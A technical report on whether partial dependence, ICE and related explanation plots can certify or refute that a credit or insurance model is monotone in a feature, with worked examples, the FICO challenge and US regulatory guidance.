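# Can global explanation tools certify that a model has a required property?

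## What would it take for a plot to certify a property of a model?

Global explanation tools describe how a trained machine learning model behaves over a whole population of inputs, usually one feature at a time. Common ones are partial dependence (PD) plots, accumulated local effects (ALE) plots and SHAP dependence plots, which draw a curve or a cloud of points for each feature. Banks and insurers use them to get an overview of models that are too large to read through, such as one that adds up the output of several hundred decision trees. Developers and regulators sometimes also take a plot as proof that the model has a required property. Most often that property is monotonicity, which means, for example, that a higher income must never lower a credit score.

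Here, a trained model is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns a number or a category. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives a small example of a lender that decides on loans from three features: the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, number of children, and current contract duration. The training data consist of five applicants.

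| Applicant | Loan granted | Contract length | Income | Number of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 5 | 17.8 | 3 |
| 4 | medium | 15 | 25.5 | 2 |
| 5 | medium | 11 | 39 | 0 |

A learning algorithm could produce the following decision tree from these rows. For contracts shorter than 10, the tree returns no loan if income is below 30 and a high loan otherwise. For contracts of 10 or longer, it returns a medium loan if income is below 50 and a high loan otherwise. The tree classifies all five applicants correctly without using the number of children.

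### Monotonicity, indifference and interaction

The model's output is f(a, z) when the feature of interest has the value a and the other features have the values z. The model is monotone in the feature if f(a, z) ≤ f(b, z) whenever a ≤ b, for every z. (For a feature that should lower the output, the inequality is reversed.) The model is indifferent to the feature if f(a, z) = f(b, z) for every a, b and z. The feature has no interaction with the others if, for any a and b, the difference f(b, z) − f(a, z) is the same for every z, so a given change in the feature has the same effect on everybody.

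Sharma and Wehrheim also define a stronger version that doesn't hold z fixed, so each person must do at least as well as anyone with the same or a lower income, even if their other features differ. Two people with equal incomes must then get the same result, because each must do at least as well as the other. Only a model that ignores every feature except income can meet this standard. Sharma and Wehrheim note that the literature mostly uses the word in the weaker sense, with z held fixed. The rest of this report does the same.

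The toy tree is monotone in income, since more income never reduces the loan in either branch, and the number of children doesn't affect its output. It is not monotone in contract length. An applicant with an income of 30, no children and a contract of 9 gets a high loan, but changing only the contract to 10 reduces the loan to medium. A pair of inputs like this, which differ only in the feature of interest and have outputs in the wrong order, is a counterexample. At an income of 25, the same change from 9 to 10 raises the result from no loan to a medium one, so contract length and income interact: the effect of one depends on the other.

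A model without interaction has a particularly simple form. Pick any reference value r for the feature and write

f(a, z) = [f(a, z) − f(r, z)] + f(r, z).

By assumption the bracket does not depend on z, so if every combination of a and z is a possible input, the model is a function of the feature plus a function of everything else. Statisticians call such a model additive in the feature. Unlike monotonicity and indifference, additivity depends on the scale of the output. For example, a logistic regression with no product terms is additive in the log-odds of default but not in the probability of default, where the same change in one feature affects some applicants more than others.

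All three definitions contain the words "for every", so one pair of inputs is enough to violate monotonicity, and a thousand pairs that satisfy it don't establish it unless they are the only possible pairs. A plot has to summarize many results, which can hide a violation. For example, we can code the tree's results as 0 for no loan, 1 for medium and 2 for high. If we then change the contract of all five applicants from 5 to 11, three of them move up a step and applicant 1 stays at high, but applicant 5, with an income of 39, falls from high to medium. The average still rises from 0.8 to 1.2, so a chart of it slopes upward even though applicant 5 is worse off.

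### Which inputs count

A claim about "every input" needs a specified domain, and there are at least three reasonable choices. The widest is all conceivable inputs, meaning anything the software will accept. A narrower one is the extended support, which contains every combination produced by varying each feature independently over its observed values. The narrowest is the data support, which contains only the combinations that can actually occur.

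Whether the toy tree counts as monotone in contract length depends on the choice. If the five applicants in the table were the only combinations that could occur, the tree would be trivially monotone, because no two of them differ in contract length alone and so no counterexample exists. On the extended support it fails. Applicant 5, with an income of 39, zero children and a contract of 11, gets a medium loan. Replacing that contract with applicant 3's contract of 5 gives a combination that isn't in the table, and the tree returns a high loan for it.

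The domains are nested, so a guarantee on a wide domain also holds on every narrower one inside it, and a counterexample on a narrow domain is also a counterexample on every wider one that contains it. Neither result carries over in the other direction. A guarantee on the data support does not establish the property outside it, and a counterexample that relies on impossible applicants may not matter to a lender.

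The data support and the extended support differ when features are dependent, that is, when their values are statistically related in the data. For example, FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released a set of home-equity credit applications in 2018. Its data dictionary, reproduced in a tutorial for the open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360, lists one feature that counts the credit inquiries about an applicant in the last six months and another that counts the same inquiries but leaves out the last seven days. The second count can never exceed the first, so nobody can have one inquiry in total and four that are more than a week old. The extended support still includes this combination if 1 appears anywhere in the first column and 4 appears anywhere in the second.

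Feature dependence is a property of the data, so the two inquiry counts would stay dependent even if a model ignored both. Interaction is a property of the model, and the toy tree would still have it if incomes and contracts were independent.

The right domain depends on the purpose. A lender who worries about typing errors, or about applicants who adjust their answers, has reason to look beyond the combinations in the training data. So does a lender who plans to use the model in a new region, which will have its own mix of applicants. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial describes such reuse as common. But the widest domain is often too wide. The FICO data use negative integers as codes for special values, and it makes no sense to ask whether risk falls as a feature "rises" from such a code to zero. FICO also limited the requirement for two features that record an applicant's worst delinquency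 as a numbered category. Risk must fall only over codes 0 to 7 for one and codes 2 to 8 for the other.

### Certifying and refuting

A check based on a plot, such as whether the curve goes up everywhere, can pass or fail. The check *certifies* a property if passing implies that the model has the property throughout the stated domain. It *refutes* the property if failing implies that the model lacks it. A check may support either implication without the other.

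Comparing randomly chosen pairs of inputs can refute the claim that a model is monotone in income, but can't certify it. One pair in the wrong order shows that the claim is false, but if all the sampled pairs are in order, the sample may have missed one that isn't. When the model is a sum of many trees, examining each tree separately can certify the claim but can't refute it. If every tree is monotone in income, so is the sum. If one tree falls with income, the others may more than make up for it, just as 2x − x rises although one of its terms falls.

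Someone who relies on a plot should know which implication they are using, because each leads to a different mistake when it doesn't hold. Wrongly taking a passing plot as proof that a model has the property can let a defective model through, while wrongly taking a failed plot as proof that the model lacks the property can lead a developer to reject or rebuild a model that has it.

### What the plots measure

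A PD plot shows the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every row of the data, for each value in turn. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction for a single row as the feature is changed in the same way, and the PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. An ALE plot adds up the average changes in prediction over small changes in the feature, using only rows whose actual feature value is nearby to calculate each average. A SHAP dependence plot has one point per row, showing how much of that row's prediction a formula from game theory assigns to the feature.

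All of them describe the model, and so do the three properties. If a credit model is monotone in income, then typing a larger number into the income field never lowers the score. This doesn't mean that a pay rise would make an applicant more likely to repay, or even that people with higher incomes repay more often. Those claims are about the world and need evidence about borrowers. Conversely, higher income may well help people repay even though a badly trained model gives some applicants a lower score for it.

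### Plots as evidence among developers

*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018), a guide for practitioners written at the software company H2O.ai, recommends PD and ICE plots for verifying that a model is monotone, both on average and at various percentiles of its predictions. It also warns that partial dependence can mislead when features are strongly correlated or interact, and therefore advises drawing ICE curves alongside PD plots.

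Hall then applies the advice to a public dataset of credit card customers. In the plots for the most recent repayment status, the predicted probability of default stays low for customers who are on time or one month late, jumps at two months and then levels off. Hall takes this to verify that the model is increasing in the feature, and also reads monotone relationships off a summary plot of SHAP values. But the training software had already forced the model to be monotone in every feature, in the direction given by the sign of that feature's correlation with default, so monotonicity was guaranteed before the plots were made. The plots are a sensible test for mistakes such as a constraint with the wrong sign, but they don't show how often a non-monotone model would have produced equally reassuring plots.

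A later benchmark of credit-default models, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), plots constrained and unconstrained versions side by side, overlaying the PD curve on ICE curves for randomly sampled borrowers. On Taiwanese credit data, the unconstrained model's predicted risk dips in places as repayment delays get longer, while the constrained model's does not. A dip in an individual curve is a counterexample to monotonicity, so the plots can disprove the property on their own. For the constrained model, the benchmark claims only that the plots "illustrate" what the constraints enforce, which is about right.

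The plots matter far more when nobody has constrained the model. The 2018 FICO challenge produced such a case. FICO invited researchers to predict, from 23 features, which of 10,459 credit-line applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their models. According to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an entry to the challenge, FICO wanted explanations of both the whole model and single predictions, and requested monotonicity on several variables. The data dictionary lists 16 features with a full monotonicity constraint, the two delinquency features with a partial one and five with none. It is less clear how binding the constraints were. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), a later study of the same data, treats monotonicity as a requirement,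 while others say FICO only encouraged it. In announcing the results, FICO described different criteria for the winning team: how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long that person needed to work through them.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used the FICO data to check an ordinary neural network for monotonicity. They trained a simpler, additive model to imitate the network and plotted the additive model's curve for each feature. From these curves they judged that the network was monotone as required in 15 of the 16 features. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. Predicted risk should have fallen as this number grew, but it rose. PD and averaged SHAP values showed the same pattern.

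Tan and colleagues then tested the exception directly by moving the feature across its range in every row and recording the network's predictions. The prediction went up for 70% of the rows. Each of those rows is a counterexample to the required decrease, at least on the extended support, so the network does lack the property. In the other 30% of rows, the prediction did not follow the curve. They report no row-by-row test for the 15 features that passed, so predictions for those features could also move the wrong way in a similar minority of rows.

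Tan and colleagues' own experiments with artificial data show how this can happen. One test function contains the terms x₂³ + x₁x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1. They observe that the product leaves the curve for x₂ unchanged, because x₁ averages zero. So the curve follows x₂³, which rises everywhere. But when x₁ is −0.9, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the function by 0.325, even though the curve rises by 0.125.

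### Plots as evidence before regulators

US insurance regulators request these plots by name. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models in stages between September 2020 and April 2021. An appendix on tree-based models followed in the summer of 2022. In *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, NAIC staff members Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024) stress that the white paper is guidance and does not change any legal standard.

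NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers models that support personal car and home insurance rates. It grades each item of information from Level 1, necessary to begin a review, to Level 4, for serious concerns that the earlier levels have not resolved. At Level 1, the insurer should supply at least one plot (PD, ALE or Shapley) for every variable in the model, and explain why the relationship is reasonable for any variable of concern. If there is no rational explanation, closer scrutiny may follow, though the NAIC adds that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected". Under a Level 2 item, the plots should be consistent with the expected direction of the relationship between a variable and the risk of loss.

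That last item is a condition on the plot, and it is looser than monotonicity. The NAIC presents the plots as aids to interpretation and does not claim that a plot with the right slope guarantees the right treatment of every policyholder. It also cautions that partial dependence calculations assume the variables are independent. The correlation matrix would help a reviewer judge how far the data are from that assumption, but it is only a Level 3 item, so a reviewer can complete a review without it.

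Some of the other items would support a stricter check. At Level 3, a regulator may obtain a way to calculate any customer's premium, and could then look for counterexamples by changing one characteristic at a time. At Level 1, the NAIC lists complete documentation of the model, such as a full set of tree diagrams, so that someone can audit its predictions later. A full set of trees in principle contains everything needed to decide whether the model is monotone, but there may be thousands of trees, and Kloese and colleagues call auditing every prediction for an insurer's whole book of business extremely difficult. Under the NAIC's draft review manual (NAIC, 2025), NAIC staff neither recommend accepting or rejecting a model nor assume any regulatory authority, so each state decides how much weight to give a plot.

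Banking supervisors have written much less on the subject. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which Hall had listed among the US rules under which a lender may have to explain its models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models, so it covers a credit score built from boosted trees.

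The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions explanation once. In discussing conceptual soundness, it says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for others. It does not name any kind of plot, mention monotonicity or set a threshold that an interpretability measure would have to meet. It does call for critical analysis of the quality and extent of developers' evidence. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. A bank may therefore include a PD plot in its validation file, but the agencies leave it to the bank and its validators to work out what the plot establishes.

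## Does a rising partial dependence curve show that the model is monotone?

A rising PD curve does not show that a model is monotone, although a falling one shows that it isn't. Both facts follow from how the curve is calculated.

### How to compute a PD curve

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence for models with too many inputs to draw directly. A prediction that depends on one or two features fits on a chart, but one that depends on 20 does not. Friedman's solution is to hold the feature of interest at a value a and average over everything else:

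PD(a) = E[f(a, Z)].

Here Z stands for the other features and E for the average over their distribution in the whole population. That distribution stays the same for every a, even if people with different incomes also tend to differ in other ways. With n rows of data, and with zᵢ for the other features in row i, the estimate is

PD(a) ≈ (1/n) × [f(a, z₁) + f(a, z₂) + … + f(a, zₙ)].

To draw the curve for income, an analyst picks a grid of incomes, such as 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 100. The analyst copies the dataset, replaces the income in every row with 20, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. That average is the height of the curve at 20. The analyst does the same for every other income on the grid and joins the points with straight lines. The averages of 0.8 and 1.2 that the toy loan tree gave for contracts of 5 and 11 are two points on a PD curve for contract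 length.

Computing a partial dependence curve takes a full pass over the data for each grid value. For the 10,459 applications in the FICO data, a grid of 50 values requires 522,950 predictions. Friedman warns that this can take a long time on large datasets and suggests using a subsample of the rows.

### What a falling curve proves

Suppose that a model is monotone in a feature, and take two grid values a < b. Going from a to b changes the estimated curve by

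PD(b) − PD(a) = (1/n) × Σ [f(b, zᵢ) − f(a, zᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all n rows. Each bracket compares two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, so in a monotone model no bracket is negative. An average of numbers that are all zero or more can't be negative either, so the curve can't fall. The same argument works for the exact curve, with an average over the population in place of the average over rows. It makes no difference whether the features are dependent or whether they interact. The only condition is that the model is monotone on the extended support, because f(a, zᵢ) can combine one person's income with another person's other features.

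Now suppose the curve falls by an amount d between a and b. The brackets then average −d, so at least one of them must be −d or lower. The row behind that bracket is a counterexample, because changing only the feature from a to b lowers the row's prediction by at least d. Drawing the curve already required both predictions for every row, so the analyst can find the worst counterexample by sorting the rows by their change from a to b. It may be an input that could never occur, such as an impossible mix of credit records, but it still refutes monotonicity on the extended support.

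Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. The PD curve for temperature rises up to about 20 degrees Celsius, levels off, and drops slightly around 30. So the data must include at least one day for which the forest predicts fewer rentals when only the temperature goes up. That drop would be enough to fail the model if it were required to be monotone, although such a requirement would make little sense here, since people may well cycle less in great heat.

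A small dip in a PD curve may not justify rejecting a model, since the curve is a noisy estimate. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show how large the noise can be. They trained a random forest on 100 rows of artificial data in which one feature had no effect on the outcome. They drew ten PD curves for that feature from the same forest, each using a different sample of 100 rows, and the curves varied. They recommend repeating the calculation on several samples, and also retraining the model if the aim is to learn the real relationship between the feature and the outcome.

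That advice is right for someone who wants to learn about the world or about the average over a whole population, but it doesn't excuse a dip in a model that has to be monotone. The dip might disappear in another sample, but each point on the curve is an average of outputs that the model actually produced, so the counterexample behind the dip remains. The only noise that matters here is the computer's rounding error, which can produce dips in the last few decimal places.

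The proof assumes that the analyst averaged predictions over rows, which software for tree models sometimes doesn't do. Friedman describes a faster method that passes each grid value down the tree without going back to the data. The method follows the matching branch where the tree splits on the feature of interest, and at any other split it follows both branches, weighting them by the fraction of training rows that went each way. Those fractions can differ between people with low and high values of the feature, which can make the curve dip even though no individual prediction falls.

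For example, suppose that a tree first splits on contract length at 10 and then, on both sides, on income. For short contracts it returns 0 for low incomes and 2 for high ones, and for long contracts it returns 1 and 3. Everyone's result goes up by 1 when the contract passes 10. Suppose also that 90% of the training rows with short contracts have high incomes, but only 10% of those with long contracts do. The fast method then gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for short contracts and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for long ones, so the curve falls by 0.6 although the tree is monotone. A dip in a plot made this way is worth confirming by averaging over rows, which here gives a rise of exactly 1.

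### How a rising curve can hide falling predictions

According to Molnar's chapter, a PD plot can show whether a relationship is "linear, monotonic, or more complex", which is true of the average relationship. But the converse of the result proved above does not hold. A rising curve does not prove that the model is monotone, because an average can be positive when some of the numbers in it are negative.

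Suppose that with each step in income, a credit score rises by 1 point for 80% of applicants and falls by 2 points for the other 20%. The PD curve has a slope of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the first group starts at 600 points and the second at 640, the scores are as follows.

| Income step | Score for 80% of applicants | Score for 20% of applicants | PD curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 640 | 608.0 |
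| 1 | 601 | 638 | 608.4 |
| 2 | 602 | 636 | 608.8 |
| 3 | 603 | 634 | 609.2 |

The curve is a straight rising line, identical to the curve of a monotone model that adds 0.4 points per step for everybody. Inspecting the curve therefore can't distinguish the two models, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

More generally, suppose that between two grid values a share p of the rows falls by an average of d, while the other rows rise by an average of u. The curve then changes by (1 − p)u − pd, so it still rises as long as

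d/u < (1 − p)/p.

If predictions fall for 20% of the rows, the curve still rises as long as their average fall is less than four times the average rise of the others. If predictions fall for 1%, their average fall can be almost 99 times the average rise of the others. The curve can rise even when most predictions fall. For example, if 70% of applicants lose 1 point and the other 30% gain 3, it rises by 0.2 points.

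The condition applies separately to each interval on the grid, and different applicants' scores can fall on different intervals. Suppose there are five groups of equal size and five steps in income. On each step, one group's scores fall by 2 points and the other four groups' scores rise by 1, with a different group falling each time. The curve rises by 0.4 on every step, as before, but no applicant's score rises on all five.

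A partial dependence (PD) curve is an average, and it is smoother than the predictions behind it. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of summary curve for neural networks. They found that the PD curves for selected features tended to be "much too smooth" on two datasets, one of them from an online lender. On the lender's data, they added up each method's curves to predict the risk score. The PD curves had a typical error of 4.31, compared with 2.35 for the curves of an additive model trained to imitate the network and 1.91 for the network itself. The PD curves leave out much of what this network does, and there is no reason to expect the missing part to be monotone.

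From the start, Friedman called the average curve a useful summary if the feature's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other features. He also said that the curve completely describes how the prediction varies with the feature when the model is additive in that feature, or when the model is a product of one function of the feature and another function of everything else.

In the product case, a rising PD curve shows that the model is monotone only if we also know that the factor that varies between applicants is never negative. The scores in the table have this product form. Each score's change from its starting value is the number of income steps times a factor that is 1 for most applicants and −2 for the remaining fifth. The PD curve correctly shows that the effect is a straight line, but for that fifth the line slopes downward.

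A rising curve does prove that the model is not monotone in the opposite direction. By the same argument as for a dip, if the average rises between two grid values, the prediction for at least one row must rise too. If a lender requires that predicted risk never rises as a feature increases, a rising PD curve for risk is enough to show that the model breaks the rule.

### What the grid can miss

Even if every row behaved the same way, a curve could rise from each grid point to the next while the model falls somewhere in between. A tree model could subtract 30 points from everyone's score for incomes between 42 and 44 and restore them above 44. A grid with adjacent points at 40 and 45 would miss this drop, and the plot would show a straight line between them. Models built from trees can have such narrow drops. As Friedman points out, boosted trees have no explicit smoothness constraint and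 can contain arbitrarily sharp jumps.

The spacing of the grid also matters. Molnar and colleagues report that many software packages use equally spaced values by default, which works badly when a feature has a few extreme values. Suppose that nearly all incomes lie between 20 and 100 thousand dollars, but one applicant earns 2 million. Twenty equally spaced points from 20 thousand to 2 million dollars are about 104 thousand apart, so only the first falls within the range of most incomes. Molnar and colleagues recommend using values sampled from the data or quantiles, which divide the rows into groups of equal size. This puts most of the points where most applicants are, but it leaves wide gaps among high earners, where a fall could still go unnoticed.

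For tree models, the right grid removes this risk completely. The prediction of a tree, or of a sum of trees, can change with income only at the thresholds where a tree splits on income. An analyst who can read the trees can list these thresholds and put one grid point in each interval they create. If the model uses 200 different income thresholds, 201 grid points show every prediction it can make for a given row as income varies. A neural network has no such list that applies to every row, so a finer grid reduces the risk but does not remove it.

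A coarse grid can make an analyst miss falls, but it can't create false ones, because a fall between two grid values is a fall between two real predictions, whatever happens in between.

### One curve for every row

Since averaging can hide the falls, an analyst can look at the predictions before averaging them. Friedman suggested doing this for a few randomly selected rows, to judge how much the effect of a feature varies. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) developed the idea into the ICE plot, in which the curve for row i shows f(a, zᵢ) as a changes. The ICE plot uses the same predictions as the PD curve, so it requires no extra ones.

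Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the plot on artificial data with a known formula. They generated 1,000 rows with three features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and computed the outcome as

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise.

When X₃ is negative, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. When X₃ is zero or more, the last term adds 10 to the slope, so the outcome rises by 5 per unit. Over the full range of X₂, the outcome therefore rises or falls by 10 units, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each case covers half of the rows, so the two slopes cancel out on average. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model of boosted trees on the data, which is a sum of trees where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Its PD curve for X₂ was nearly flat, as if the feature hardly mattered. The ICE plot showed two groups of roughly straight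 lines, one rising steeply and the other falling steeply.

Molnar and colleagues later repeated the demonstration with slightly different numbers and a random forest of 500 trees. They again found a nearly flat PD curve, even though the ICE curves diverged strongly. Their version also has a feature that is not part of the interaction. Its ICE curves all rise with only small variations, so averaging them loses little information.

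The curve in these examples is flat because the split is even. If X₃ were zero or more in 60% of the rows, the average slope in Goldstein and colleagues' formula would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. The PD curve would rise gently and look like mild support for monotonicity, even though predictions would fall steeply for 40% of the rows.

Goldstein and colleagues found something close to this in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The PD curve for pH, which is higher for less acidic wines, was a rising line. The ICE curves for high-alcohol wines mostly followed it. But for many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score fell as pH increased from its lowest values, and it began to rise again only at pH levels where the data contained no such wines. Across the full range of pH, predicted scores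 varied by roughly 40% of the range of the actual scores.

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their directions hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore offer two variants. A centred ICE curve shows the change from a reference value r:

f(a, zᵢ) − f(r, zᵢ).

They advise using the lowest or highest observed value of the feature as r. With the lowest value, all the curves start at zero, and any row whose curve later drops below zero is a counterexample, because its prediction has fallen below its starting point. A curve that stays above zero can still fall partway, for instance from 8 to 5. If the feature doesn't interact with the others, all the centred curves coincide.

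A derivative ICE curve shows the estimated slope at each value of the feature. This is the closest match to the definition of monotonicity, because a smooth model is monotone for a given row if the slope is never negative. Goldstein and colleagues applied it to a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, with the average age of the homes as the feature. The PD curve was largely flat. The slopes were close to zero for every neighbourhood up to an age of about 60, and above that some were positive and others negative. The centred curves ended as much as 14% of the price range apart.

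A forest, however, is a sum of step functions. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so any derivative curve depends on how the software estimates slopes from the steps. For tree models, a negative value on that curve is a good place to look for a counterexample to monotonicity, but confirming one requires comparing the model's predictions at two inputs.

ICE curves can spread apart even when a model is monotone. In a random forest that Goldstein and colleagues trained to predict diabetes among 332 Pima Indians, the predicted risk rose steeply with skin thickness for some people and stayed flat for many others. This difference shows that skin thickness interacts with other features, but monotonicity allows flat curves as well as rising ones.

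Whether the interaction exists in the real world doesn't matter either. Goldstein and colleagues also tested whether the wine data contain an interaction between pH and the other measurements. They created 19 artificial datasets in which pH had the same effect on every wine, trained a network on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. The real plot was hard to pick out, so they found only modest evidence that the interaction was more than a quirk of the network. The falling predictions still matter to someone who has to approve the network, because the network will apply them to new wines.

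### What ICE curves can still miss

An ICE plot covers only the rows that the analyst draws. If a model's score falls as income rises for just 1% of customers, a chart of 100 randomly chosen rows has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99 to the power of 100). Many charts show far fewer rows. In a simulated example, Hall draws 11 ICE curves, for rows at the minimum, the maximum and each decile of the model's predictions. Eleven randomly chosen rows would have a 57% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of customers. Choosing rows by predicted score guarantees a spread of scores, but it can still miss customers whose scores fall as income rises, because their predicted scores may be similar to other customers'.

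Using every row in the dataset avoids this problem for the people in the data, but not for future applicants with new combinations of features. Goldstein and colleagues suggest also drawing ICE curves for randomly generated inputs to explore other regions. Finding no violations in a random sample can support a claim about how common they are, but cannot rule them out. ICE curves also have the same gaps between grid points as the PD curve. For a tree model, an analyst can close those gaps by placing one grid point between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. The curves then show whether the model is monotone in that feature, but only for the rows in the sample.

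Drawing more rows makes the chart harder to read. Thousands of curves merge into a solid band, which hides any line that dips slightly inside it. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the 5,000 wines to avoid clutter, which brings back the first problem. A fall of 2 points is also hard to see on an axis that covers 500.

It is better to check for falls with a program than by eye. The numbers behind an ICE plot form a table with one row per data point and one column per grid value. A short program can subtract each entry from the next one in its row and list every negative result. The analyst can then report how many rows contain a fall, how large the largest one is and at which feature values it occurs. A plot is still useful for understanding the falls, especially if it uses colours or separate panels to distinguish groups of people.

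### The FICO network

Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on their FICO network, varying the months since an applicant last opened an account across the feature's range in every row. Predicted risk should have fallen as the months increased, but it rose for 70% of the applicants. FICO's data come from real, anonymized applications for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. They used 9,861 of these applications. Their network had two hidden layers of 512 units each and, given one good and one bad applicant at random, ranked the two correctly about 79% of the time.

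Tan and colleagues built two versions of the additive model to imitate the network, one from trees and the other from smooth curves called splines. Each was trained to match the network's output, measured in log-odds. The typical difference was 0.15 for the trees and 0.14 for the splines, and adding up the network's PD curves did almost as well, with 0.16. The network was therefore close to additive on these data, and Tan and colleagues observe that many features have almost straight-line effects. A real credit model is unlikely to offer a much more favourable setting for summary curves.

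The rise in the PD curve for months since the last new account was enough to show that the network broke the rule on the extended support. The rising curves in the two additive models were only a reason to suspect this, because they come from fitting a second model and the proof about averages of real predictions doesn't apply to them.

The direct test, which produced the same numbers that an ICE plot would show, showed how common the problem was. Tan and colleagues don't say whether the 70% increased at every step or only from one end of the range to the other, or what happened to the other 30%.

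If predictions for those 30% fell, the network was not monotone in either direction. The PD curve would still have risen as long as their average fall was less than about 2.3 times the average rise for the others. So even when an additive model closely approximates the network, predictions for nearly a third of the applicants could fall while the curve rises.

Some of the altered applications in the test cannot exist. The test changed the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, but left the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months as it was. The network therefore scored applicants who had, for example, opened two accounts in the last 12 months but none in the last 24. A PD curve for the changed feature also averages over such impossible applications.

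## What happens when the curve averages over inputs that never occur?

A PD curve for one of two dependent features usually averages over some impossible rows, as with the FICO network. The curve can therefore rise while the model falls in every realistic comparison, or the reverse. If the model only has to be monotone on the data support, the curve can neither certify nor refute that property.

### How impossible rows enter the average

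The second of FICO's two inquiry counts leaves out the last seven days, so it can't exceed the first. Suppose three applicants have the counts (0, 0), (2, 1) and (5, 4). To compute the curve for the first count at 0, the analyst sets it to 0 in every row, which gives (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 4). The last two are impossible. At 5, the rows become (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 4). All three are possible, although the first describes an unusual person whose five inquiries all came in the last seven days. Molnar and colleagues object that global methods give such artificial rows the same weight as realistic ones.

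Stronger dependence between features produces more of these rows. For example, two features might each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. In real rows, the difference between the first feature and 0.9 times the second has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, so about 95% of rows have a difference between −0.87 and 0.87. A PD calculation pairs values of the first feature with values of the second from unrelated rows. If its grid follows the first feature's distribution, the standard deviation of the difference grows to √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35. Only about 48% of the combinations then stay within the same limits, so more than half of the predictions behind the curve are for unusual or impossible inputs.

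A correlation matrix can miss the problem because, as Molnar and colleagues point out, two features can be highly dependent with a correlation near zero. For example, if one feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and another is its square, their correlation is zero, although the first determines the second exactly. Molnar and colleagues recommend adding at least one measure that detects nonlinear dependence.

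### A rising curve for a falling model

Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, each take the values 0, 1 and 2 and never differ by more than 1. The seven possible pairs are equally likely, and the model returns −x₁ for each. For the two impossible pairs, it returns −7 at (0, 2) and 5 at (2, 0). The table shows the output for every pair, with the impossible ones in italics.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | PD curve |
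|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | *−7* | −2 |
| x₁ = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ = 2 | *5* | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Share of rows | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | |

The last row shows how often each value of x₂ occurs, and the curve weights the columns by these shares:

PD(0) = (2 × 0 + 3 × 0 + 2 × (−7)) / 7 = −2

PD(1) = (2 × (−1) + 3 × (−1) + 2 × (−1)) / 7 = −1

PD(2) = (2 × 5 + 3 × (−2) + 2 × (−2)) / 7 = 0.

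The curve rises by 1 at each step, but the output falls as x₁ increases in all five pairs of possible inputs that differ only in x₁. In the earlier credit-score example, by comparison, 20% of applicants lost points while the curve rose. With one row for each possible input, the calculation uses 21 predictions, and the four for impossible inputs are enough to reverse the slope. A row-by-row check would still detect the problem, because the ICE curve for each value of x₂ falls on at least one step.

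The reversal doesn't require outputs as extreme as −7 and 5, which are far outside the model's normal range of −2 to 0. It also occurs when both features run from 0 to 9, again never more than 1 apart and with all 28 possible pairs equally likely. The model still returns −x₁ for possible pairs. For impossible pairs, it returns −9 when x₂ is larger and 0 when x₁ is larger. The model also gives both of these outputs for some possible pairs, yet the PD curve rises at every step, from about −7.4 to −1.6. When the features are more strongly dependent, impossible pairs make up more of the average, so less extreme outputs for those pairs can outweigh the rest.

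### False alarms

Reversing the sign of every output in the table produces the opposite mistake. The model's output now rises with x₁ in all five realistic comparisons, but the PD curve falls from 2 to 1 to 0. The proof that a falling curve implies a counterexample still holds. When x₂ is 2, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 7 to 1, but the input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 never occurs. A reviewer who needs monotonicity only on the data support would be wrong to reject this model.

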